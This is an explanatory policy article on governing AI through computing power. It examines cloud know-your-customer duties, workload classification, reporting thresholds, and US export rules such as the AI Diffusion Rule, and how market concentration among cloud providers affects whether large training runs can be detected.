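# Cloud competition policy and the governance of AI through computing power

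## Why governing AI through computing power depends on who owns it

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over the internet. Three American companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, collect about three fifths of what the world's businesses spend on it, and competition authorities in the United Kingdom and the European Union have investigated how hard it is for customers to leave them. The same companies own a large share of the specialised chips that developers use to build advanced AI. Over the past few years, researchers and governments have looked for ways to oversee AI through those chips, an approach usually called compute governance. For instance, a government could require whoever rents out the chips to report very large computing jobs to a regulator. Compute governance is easier when few companies hold the chips, while competition policy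 mostly aims to increase the number of companies that do. The questions are whether remedies that spread AI computing power over more providers would weaken safety oversight, and whether that oversight is worth leaving so much computing power in a few hands.

### What compute is, and how a developer gets it

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers can use this number to set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The US government's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President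 Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Some arithmetic gives an idea of the size. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a developer gets some 30% of that in practice. On those figures one chip would need more than 10,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand chips would need about 39 days. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results all through the run, which is inefficient over long distances, so developers usually pack them together in one place and join them with very fast networking. Hence the large data centre. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, before cooling. Company disclosures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's whole fleet at about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from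 0.2 two years earlier. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI.)

Running one copy of a trained model takes much less computing power than training it. A copy may need only a few dozen chips, though a popular service needs thousands. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and doing research and training.

A developer can buy chips or rent time on someone else's. A compute provider is any firm that owns or operates AI computing on a large scale, whether it rents the capacity out or uses it itself. The very large cloud companies, such as AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer and smaller, and mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers had in use in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of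 an H100's. The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use (median, millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
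| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly its parent company's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own chips |

By these medians, the two renters, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for a little under half of the compute the five use. Most of the rest runs on chips owned by the developer or its parent, with no independent provider between the developer and the regulator. The division between renters and owners is also changing. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, while Anthropic has planned to buy a large number of Google's chips.

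### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a better means of regulating AI than data, algorithms or talent. The first is that it is detectable. A site for frontier training can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars, and it needs permits and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can usually find it, using satellite images if necessary. But they cannot see what work is going on inside. Most data centres run AI jobs alongside ordinary ones, and a regulator has to ask the operator which is which.

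Compute is also excludable. Users reach a chip through a network connection controlled by whoever has the chip, so a provider can cut a customer off. Nobody can cut off access to a published dataset or algorithm in this way, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

Regulators can set a threshold for computing power because it is measurable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, and cloud companies already track usage because they often bill by the chip-hour. There is no comparable unit for a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. Very few companies produce advanced AI chips, and a newcomer would need many years and billions of dollars to join them. A developer can therefore hardly assemble a large cluster without buying these companies' chips, directly or secondhand.

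These properties would give a regulator three capacities. The first is visibility, meaning knowledge of who is developing and deploying what. Providers could identify their customers, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC), and report very large jobs. They could also use billing and technical data to infer what kind of job a customer is running, which is called workload classification. For example, chips that serve the public constantly exchange traffic with the internet, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored locally. An official chip registry would record who holds which advanced AI chips and be updated when they change hands or move. It would show where the chips are but not what they are being used for.

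Allocation means steering compute towards some developers and uses and away from others. Examples include public computing clusters for academics and the US export controls of October 2022, which barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations.

Enforcement is the capacity to act when someone breaks a rule. A provider could demand the results of a safety audit before it gives a customer access to a large cluster, and withdraw access later if the customer misbehaves. Sastry and colleagues prefer that regulators set the rules and providers carry them out, because providers earn money by granting access. They also discuss chips that would stop working without a valid digital licence, but call such built-in enforcement highly speculative. Later proposals divide the provider's part into the roles of securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

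Governing AI through computing power has limits. Algorithms improve, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations each year, and some specialised models never needed many. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the executive order's threshold. Sastry and colleagues accept these limits and confine their approach to industrial-scale computing. They argue that as long as more compute keeps improving models, the most capable models at any given time will probably come from the few developers who can afford the most compute. This argument is weaker if developers learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

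### Making chips and owning them

When people say that compute is concentrated, they may mean that few companies make the chips or that few companies own them and rent them out. These two kinds of concentration have different causes, and different policies depend on each.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including chips not used for AI, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung follows with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Both reports use data from the research firm TrendForce.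 TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing alone has been even higher, at about 90% in 2020.

Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's share of the GPU market suggests. Sastry and colleagues put that share at over 90% for data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use, but the figure leaves out other types of chip that cloud companies design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. Google's own chip, the TPU, supplies about three quarters of that, so the TPUs Google holds make up nearly a fifth of the total.

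Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate rests on company disclosures and analysts' figures and misses some owners, including buyers of chips smuggled into China. It counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company rather than the customer, which is the right method for assessing who can switch them off. Nvidia's disclosures, which Epoch AI also uses, similarly suggest that ownership is concentrated, since its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

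Shares of cloud revenue are a poor stand-in for shares of AI compute. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures showing that AWS had 26% of a $168 billion market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. This revenue comes from storage and ordinary business computing as well as AI. Meta is one of the five big owners of AI chips, but it is not on the list because it had no cloud division as of mid-2026. Anthropic is on the list, with 2%, though it owns very little of the hardware it uses. The three leaders' combined share of revenue slipped from 62% to 61% over the year, while the five big owners' share of AI compute rose by eight points in less than two years.

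Everyone else can gain chips even as the largest owners' share rises. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held from early 2024 to the end of 2025, compute outside the five companies grew roughly sixfold while its share fell from 37% to 29%. A competition authority will care mostly about the share. A safety regulator also needs to know how many firms could host a very large training run, and that number can rise while the market becomes more concentrated. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top frontier labs, although the labs' share may grow a lot within a few years.

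The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds few suppliers and high barriers to entry at each level of the supply chain, with more and more firms active on several levels at once. Cloud competition remedies act on one part of that chain. A conduct remedy changes how a firm behaves but not who owns it, for instance by making it cheaper for customers to switch. Structural separation forbids one firm from owning two kinds of business, such as a cloud and an AI developer. Neither would create a competitor to ASML or take orders away from TSMC. Export controls apply when chips are sold, so regulators would still have the same few sellers to watch. The same is true of a chip registry, though it might have to track more owners after the sale. A cloud remedy could greatly affect customer identification, workload classification and the power to cut off service, because these all depend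 on the company that rents out the chips.

### Two opposite worries

A regulator might rely on cloud providers to identify customers, notice very large training runs and cut off developers who break the rules. With five providers, it has five reporting systems to audit, and a developer rejected by all five has almost nowhere else to go. With fifty, a customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can look for the least strict provider, and a young company short of revenue has the strongest reason to be that provider. A developer could also split its work among several providers so that none sees enough to cross a threshold. Many cloud remedies aim to make switching easy, which makes both tactics easier too. Careful checks by most providers don't help much, because a dangerous run needs only one lax provider with a big enough cluster. A remedy could therefore succeed completely as competition policy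 and, by doing so, remove the small number of checkpoints on which oversight relied.

The reverse worry is that safety duties entrench the largest firms. Checking customers, securing data centres and reporting to governments takes lawyers and engineers, and a hyperscaler can spread their cost over far more revenue than a neocloud can. Sastry and colleagues record the objection that licences for large-scale compute could create barriers to competition, centralise power and invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A regulator that has built its system around five firms may also come to prefer keeping the number at five. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models themselves, so a duty to examine customers' training runs would have them inspecting rivals' work, and a power to refuse service would let them decide whether a competitor can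 train at all.

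## The proposal to make cloud providers watch for large training runs

Banks must find out who their customers are and report suspicious payments to the government. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. They started from a gap in American export controls. From October 2022, Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could still rent them over the internet, and American cloud companies did not have to check who they were. Egan and Heim preferred monitoring to having Congress ban such rentals outright, partly because a provider can cut off rented compute at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The US government could also use the providers' records to see who was training the most capable models in the United States.

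A few months later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded this customer check into a general role for cloud providers in AI regulation. This proposal is more ambitious and depends more on there being few providers.

### A bank-style check that starts at a certain size

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, a provider's duty begins when a customer reaches a threshold of total operations. The provider can work out that total from its own billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use, and the share of top speed that such jobs usually reach.

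Few customers would approach the threshold without the provider noticing. A run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, and the developer must reserve thousands of linked chips in advance, normally by negotiating with a sales team. Egan and Heim therefore expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well over it. For those whose use grows during a contract, they suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reaches it before passing the checks would lose access.

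The checks would resemble those of a bank. The provider would ask for proof of incorporation and the names of the directors and of the people who ultimately own or control the company. It would also ask in general terms what the compute is for and whether the customer is subletting it, and would then watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose. The provider would have to report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government, for instance because the source of their money is unclear or because they want far more compute than today's leading models need.

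The history of banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports increased sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could try to split up a large training run in the same way.

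### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects buildings, machines and networks to stop anyone from stealing a trained model or bringing down a service that many others depend on. Developers remain responsible for their own software and staff. Heim and colleagues think that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They want stricter standards for any provider that hosts frontier models. One provider's improvements would protect all the developers it serves.

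As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who used how much compute and when. It already does much of this for billing. The records could help a government see how compute is distributed across the economy, or help investigators trace a harmful model to the company that trained it. In many cases the provider would share them with the government only in response to a warrant, a legal request or a suspected violation. It might have to report in advance only for very large training runs.

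Verification takes more effort, because the provider has to compare a customer's declaration with data from the hardware. Suppose a developer rents enough chips to cross a reporting threshold but declares that it trained several small models, each below the threshold. The provider can check whether the chips worked in separate groups or all together on one job. If the data doesn't match the declaration, the provider asks the customer for an explanation and can pass the case to the regulator.

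Finally, a provider can act as an enforcer by withholding compute. It could refuse a large cluster to a developer who has not notified the government, slow down a suspicious job while someone investigates, or close an account. Providers can do this today because they control the machines. They cannot yet block a particular model while leaving the customer's other work running, because they normally cannot tell which model a job involves. Heim and colleagues keep this role separate from verification. A provider might refuse access because of a tip from the police, and a violation it discovers might lead to a fine with no loss of access.

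The proposal also requires someone to supervise the providers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and perhaps licences. Their proposal covers companies that use their chips internally, although when a developer owns its hardware, there is no independent provider to contradict a false report.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and reviewed the privacy policies of several more. They found that the providers already had most of the information needed.

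| Information | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking ordered | Whether the customer could train a frontier model at all | Hardly |
| Hours of use | The most operations the customer can have performed | Hardly |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training a model or serving users | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
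| Network traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working on one job | Yes, probably with a loss of efficiency |
| Code, training data and settings | Which model the customer is building, and from what | The provider does not normally see it |

A provider can use the first two rows to estimate the size of a job, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. The result is an upper limit, because the customer may have run many small jobs or left some chips idle. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s running at 34% of top speed. That looks high, since about 38,000 would be enough at the chip's usual rating. Either way, few customers at any one provider have access to that many.

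The other rows help with workload classification. A frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly steady rate for weeks, and the chips exchange data in regular patterns. In 2024 the best evidence that software could recognise such patterns came from an academic computing cluster at MIT, where classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. Heim and colleagues were cautious about this result because the jobs had mostly been run by researchers, on few kinds of hardware, and real customers would be more varied. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm could lead to an innocent company being reported to the regulator. So they would treat the classifier's answer as a reason to ask questions, and would collect a declaration from the customer beforehand.

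The evidence has since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training, so a provider with a thousand such jobs would have about 30 false alarms to investigate.

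The researchers also tried to fool the classifier. Over five rounds they invented twenty families of disguise, retraining the classifier after each round. On types of disguise it had not seen before, it was still right about 92% of the time on average, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones. The largest jobs in the experiment ran on eight data-centre chips, and a frontier run uses thousands of times as many. Large runs may be easier to spot, since the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the training that used more than one chip, but nobody has shown this on a frontier cluster.

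Someone outside the cloud provider may also be able to classify workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings. A regulator who could attach such probes would not have to trust the operator's readings, which matters most when the operator is also the developer.

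Without access to code and data, however, providers cannot use any of these methods to establish what a model is for. A provider can tell a regulator that a customer has very probably used 10²⁶ operations for training, but not whether the training data included the genetic sequences of viruses, whether the developer ran the safety tests it promised, or what the results were. Heim and colleagues reject letting providers read customers' files and hope instead for confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip certifies a particular fact about a job and reveals nothing else. Chips with such protected areas are on sale, but in 2024 nobody had fully tested them for this purpose.

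*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty proposed mechanisms by how ready they are. Billing records get the highest rating, and so does workload classification as long as customers cooperate. Customer identification is rated one step lower because providers would have to coordinate. Ansari's main reservation about billing records is that each provider has only its own, so nobody adds up what a customer has rented from several providers.

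### How many providers it takes to hide a run

Heim and colleagues give two reasons for working through providers. A provider typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach all of them through it, and few companies can host a frontier training run. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few customers of a few American companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, although they add that the exact number is not significant.

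Some arithmetic shows where the number does become significant. Suppose a developer spreads a run of C operations over n providers. The parts add up to C, so they cannot all be smaller than C/n, and at least one provider must host C/n or more. If C/n is at least as large as the reporting threshold T, that provider sees a reportable run. The regulator can therefore be sure of a sighting only while

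n ≤ C/T.

A developer can stay below the threshold at every provider by dividing a training run evenly among enough of them. The number of providers must exceed the size of the run divided by the threshold. For a run of 10²⁷ operations and a threshold of 10²⁶, that means more than ten providers. If the developer used eleven, each would see only about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Heim and colleagues arrive at the same figure by assuming that the threshold sits just above today's largest models and that each new generation needs about ten times as much compute as the last. Someone who wanted to hide a next-generation model would then have to split the training across more than ten providers with enough spare chips. They think it would be very hard to find that many, and harder still to do so unnoticed. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that newer training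 methods make splitting a run more feasible, but they still expect the largest cloud companies to stay in the lead.

The limit of ten providers applies only to a run ten times the size of the threshold. For a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations the limit is two, so a developer could hide it by splitting it among three providers. The market already has more than three, so new competitors matter only for runs several times larger. If five companies can host part of a large run, a developer could hide only runs smaller than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If fifteen can, that ceiling rises to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

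A regulator could make up for this loss by requiring reports at a lower level of use. If providers reported customers at Egan and Heim's 50% warning level, the limit in the example would rise from ten to twenty, and reporting at 10²⁵ operations would raise it to a hundred. Heim and colleagues suggest paying attention to use below the threshold, partly to catch people who split up their runs. Providers would have to check more customers, but hardly any hobbyists, since 10²⁵ operations still take nearly 4,000 H100s for 90 days.

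The formula also works only if every provider counts correctly and knows which accounts belong to the same customer. A provider that does not report, or that operates in a country without such rules, can host the entire run undetected, however many competitors it has. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international adoption essential, and they expect some governments to offer laxer rules to attract business.

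### How many firms a regulator would have to supervise

Concentration should also save the regulator work, because it leaves fewer companies to audit. Suppose three providers have 35%, 30% and 20% of all AI compute, and fifteen small ones have 1% each. The regulator can cover 90% of the compute by supervising eight firms, the big three and five of the small ones. If twenty firms have 5% each, it has to supervise eighteen to cover the same share. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, which is closer to the first example than to the second.

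But 90% coverage is an odd goal for a safety regulator, because a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny needs only one unsupervised host. To cover everyone, the regulator has to supervise eighteen firms in the concentrated market, barely fewer than the twenty in the evenly divided one.

The saving returns if the small firms could not host a very large run, or a substantial part of one, because only companies that could do so need watching. The number of such companies depends on the size of the run. On Epoch AI's median estimates, five leading developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most AI compute probably went to other users, so the world total was probably more than 12 million. If it was exactly 12 million, a firm with a 1% share would have 120,000 and a firm with 5% would have 600,000. The table shows how many firms in each invented market could then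 host a run on their own within 90 days.

| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days | Possible hosts, three large firms and fifteen small | Possible hosts, twenty equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 38,000 | 18 | 20 |
| 10²⁷ | 380,000 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 × 10²⁷ | 1,150,000 | 3 | 0 |

Market concentration hardly matters for runs of 10²⁶ operations, the old American reporting threshold, because even firms with a 1% share are big enough to host them. For runs ten times larger, concentration matters a great deal, and the regulator of the even market has nearly seven times as many companies to watch. In the last row, the even market is safer because no firm there could host the run alone, and a developer who split it among all twenty would still have to place at least 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations with one of them, above the threshold.

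These counts are generous to the small firms because they assume that a provider would give its whole fleet to a single customer and that all its chips could work together. But fleets are growing. The world's AI compute has increased about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a firm that kept its 1% share could host a run of 10²⁷ operations after a year. The number of firms that could host a run of any fixed size therefore grows every year, even if competition authorities do nothing. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. Raising it as the largest training runs grow would keep the number of possible hosts small, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, which is a reason to lower it.

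### Letting rivals compare their records

So far each provider has known only its own customers. If providers could compare records, they could add up the parts of a divided run, and the limit of C/T would disappear. Kryś and colleagues think that divided runs will be hard to detect without such sharing. Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they assume that providers identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They think the main obstacle is political and legal, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure.

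Competition law is one difficulty. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict the exchange of information between competitors, and Heim and colleagues give the same warning about details of training runs and other client data. A cloud company that saw a rival's orders could learn how much capacity each customer will need and when, which would help it set prices. A provider that develops its own models could also learn when a competitor is about to train its next one. Sharing is practical because there are few providers, but competition authorities usually worry most about such exchanges in markets with few sellers, where it is easier to collude.

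Egan and Heim found one encouraging precedent. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce American antitrust law, said that a properly designed scheme for companies to share information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The precedent is imperfect because a list of large compute orders reveals much more about prices and demand than the technical traces of an attack do. Egan and Heim asked the two agencies to publish guidance for compute providers, and suggested that Congress could protect the exchange by law. They also mentioned private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists to each other.

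A simpler solution is for every provider to report to the regulator and for none to see the others' data. Seferis and Fist allow for this, with code numbers in place of customers' names. It also works better when there are many providers. Comparing records in pairs takes ten links among five providers and 190 among twenty, but reporting to a central body takes only one link per provider. A regulator that received reports from all twenty could add up the parts of a divided run about as well as one that received them from five, provided that all twenty were honest and used the same format. Dispersed ownership would then only add some auditing work for the regulator.

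Enforcement needs a central body even more. A developer refused by one provider can try another, and in a market with twenty providers it may have many left to try. The providers cannot agree whom to turn away, because competition law usually restricts boycotts organised by competitors. An order from the regulator to all of them would avoid this problem. Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on when developers may use large-scale compute, and for official channels between providers and government.

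### What the duties might do to competition

When *Governing Through the Cloud* came out, the FTC and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority were already examining cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers. The FTC had opened its inquiry in January 2024. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues write that they expect their scheme to have only a limited effect on competition, because it would apply only to providers that can support AI on a very large scale and to customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They leave a fuller analysis to others.

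In their list of unsolved problems, they admit that new duties can raise barriers to entry for firms with fewer resources and so strengthen the hyperscalers. As remedies, they propose clear rules, checking tools available to any provider, and help with open-source software from NIST, the American standards agency.

The optimistic footnote is plausible for a provider that already has a frontier customer. The salaries of a few compliance staff are a minor expense next to a hundred-million-dollar contract, and most of the data comes from existing systems. The footnote is less convincing for a company that hopes to win its first such customer. A reliable classifier must be trained on labelled examples of jobs run on the provider's own types of hardware. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers with similar equipment build these datasets together, but a newcomer outside the group would have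 to pay for its own before earning anything from frontier training. The threshold exempts a small provider only until it begins to compete for the hyperscalers' largest customers.

A lower reporting threshold would make this worse. With more providers in the market, a regulator would naturally ask for reports at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, so that a run divided among providers still shows up somewhere. That would extend the duties to companies with training runs a tenth of the size, many of which the original scheme would have left alone. Heim and colleagues expect limited effects, but they were not considering these companies. If providers reported to a central body, the regulator could detect divided runs with less need for a lower threshold, but only if the reports included totals for customers still below the existing one.

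## US rules on identifying who rents advanced chips

Since January 2024 the US Commerce Department has put forward three sets of rules that would make companies find out who uses advanced AI chips. The first, which would require American cloud companies to check their customers, has only been proposed. Commerce published the second, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. The third, on remote access to chips abroad, took effect on 19 November 2026. All three are mainly meant to keep computing power away from China and from hackers, and none requires anyone to find out whether an AI model is safe. They are still the closest American regulators have come to the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, and they treat large and small providers quite differently.

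Export controls did not cover rented chips because of a legal interpretation from 2009. That January, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends in work and gets back results, while the chip stays where it is. So a data centre in Malaysia could buy chips that Chinese companies were not allowed to buy and legally rent them to those companies.

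### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would apply to American companies of any size that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning basic computing on which customers run their own software. The definition includes storage, free trials and the small virtual servers that people rent to host a website, so a firm with ten employees would need a written identification programme, as Amazon would. The proposal would require checks before a customer can open an account, whereas Egan and Heim wanted them to begin only when a customer's use reached a very high threshold.

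The provider must first determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. A beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If all of them are American, the provider has no further duties for that account. If not, it must collect names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and the IP addresses used to access the account, then verify the customer's identity through documents or other means. It must also decide in advance when it will refuse, restrict or close an account it cannot verify. It must keep the records for at least two years after the account closes.

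A foreign company cannot avoid the check by setting up a subsidiary in Delaware, because the provider has to look at the subsidiary's owners. Even a provider with no foreign customers has to take reasonable steps to confirm that people who claim to be American are.

The proposal also covers foreign resellers, which rent computing from an American provider and sublet it. The American provider must ensure that each reseller runs its own programme for identifying customers. Without this duty, customers could easily avoid the check by renting the same chips from a reseller. The duty also makes the largest clouds supervise smaller businesses that depend on them. A company that only resells may adopt its supplier's programme if the supplier agrees. This saves a small reseller money but ties it more closely to a supplier that may also be its competitor.

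Providers would also report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software or writing convincing fraudulent messages. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions for such models separately, and would have needed one that providers could measure, such as training compute.

One clause is relevant to customers who divide their work among several clouds. Providers would generally have to withhold identity records from third parties, but they could share "threat information" with other American providers or with industry groups, which they might do to warn others about a suspicious customer. The clause does not exempt anyone from antitrust law, so it would not settle the concerns that Egan and Heim raised about competitors comparing orders.

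Commerce wrote the proposal for an industry with a great many providers, so nothing in it depends on there being few. It said that each programme should suit the provider's size, products and risks, though every programme must include the same minimum steps. The bigger gap is that a foreign cloud company with no American owner and no site in the United States would have no duties, so a customer who did not want to answer the identity questions could go there. This gap would remain even if the American market stayed concentrated, and breaking up that market would do little to widen it.

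The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training. Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in January 2021 to address foreign hackers' use of American clouds, remained as the basis for identifying customers. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. In June 2026 members of Congress announced a bill to impose a similar duty by law. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce had finished its rule.

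### The AI Diffusion Rule and its trusted operators

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes how the rule divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips without a licence. Most other countries could expect approval within limits, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusal. The rule also controlled exports of the trained weights of the most capable closed AI models.

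The rules set limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed each company building data centres in the middle tier to buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence. Companies buying more needed either a licence, in which case their chips counted against an allocation for the whole country, or "validated end user" status. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Multiple Rules Targeting Technology Sector* explains that companies from anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries could apply for the national version of this status. The universal version was for companies from the United States and its close allies. The table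 converts the limits into H100s.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Individual buyers | About 1,700 H100s a year |
| Ordinary licence | Companies without special status | They share a country allocation of about 50,000 H100s |
| National validated end user | Approved companies from most countries | A separate allocation for each company in each country, reaching about 320,000 H100s over two years |
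| Universal validated end user | Approved companies from the United States and close allies | At most 25% of the company's AI compute outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one of them; American companies had to keep at least half at home |

The universal status was by far the best of these for a hyperscaler, because its caps were percentages. If the world had 12 million H100-equivalents of AI compute at the end of 2025, the five largest owners had about 1.7 million each on average. The 7% cap for a single country would then have allowed such an owner about 120,000 chips there, more than twice what all the companies without special status had to share. A neocloud with 100,000 chips could have applied for the same status, but its 7% would have been only 7,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security also confirmed, in its answers to exporters' questions, that validated operators'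 chips did not count against a country's allocation, so an approved American company did not have to compete for the chips that local companies without the status had to share.

BIS had a security reason for this. Operators with validated status had to meet detailed standards for protecting their sites and systems and for reporting to the government, and a few operators with many data centres are easier to inspect than many operators with one each. The caps limited how much computing power even a trusted company could move abroad, but they did not limit its market share, because a hyperscaler that doubled its fleet would also double its allowance.

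Small buyers also had to certify how they would use the chips. According to JD Supra, anyone shipping 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) under the small-order exception had to notify BIS first.

The rule also involved cloud companies in checking customers. If a provider was helping to train a controlled model for a company from outside the allied countries, BIS listed this as a "red flag". The provider should then ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. Buyers in allied countries had to sign a promise not to rent out their chips for such training without permission. The provider's role was close to that of the verifier Heim and colleagues describe, except that the provider checked where a model would go rather than how dangerous it was.

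Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. The existing ban on supplying companies from China remained. According to a summary on Mondaq, BIS explained in 2026 guidance that the non-enforcement policy covered only controls based on a chip's destination, and only when no company from an embargoed country was involved.

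A year later, on 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that an instruction not to enforce a regulation against anybody is itself a rule (summarised in Pillsbury, 2026). The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and BIS had not submitted the announcement. The planned rescission did not yet have to be submitted, because Commerce had not taken any final action that Congress could review.

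After the decision, the regulation remained legally in force, but nobody was enforcing it. The government has five years to bring a case under the export laws, so a later administration could in principle have pursued sales made in 2025. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking transactions against the rule and judge the risk themselves. A hyperscaler has lawyers who can make that judgement, but a company with one compliance officer probably has to buy the advice or give up the sale.

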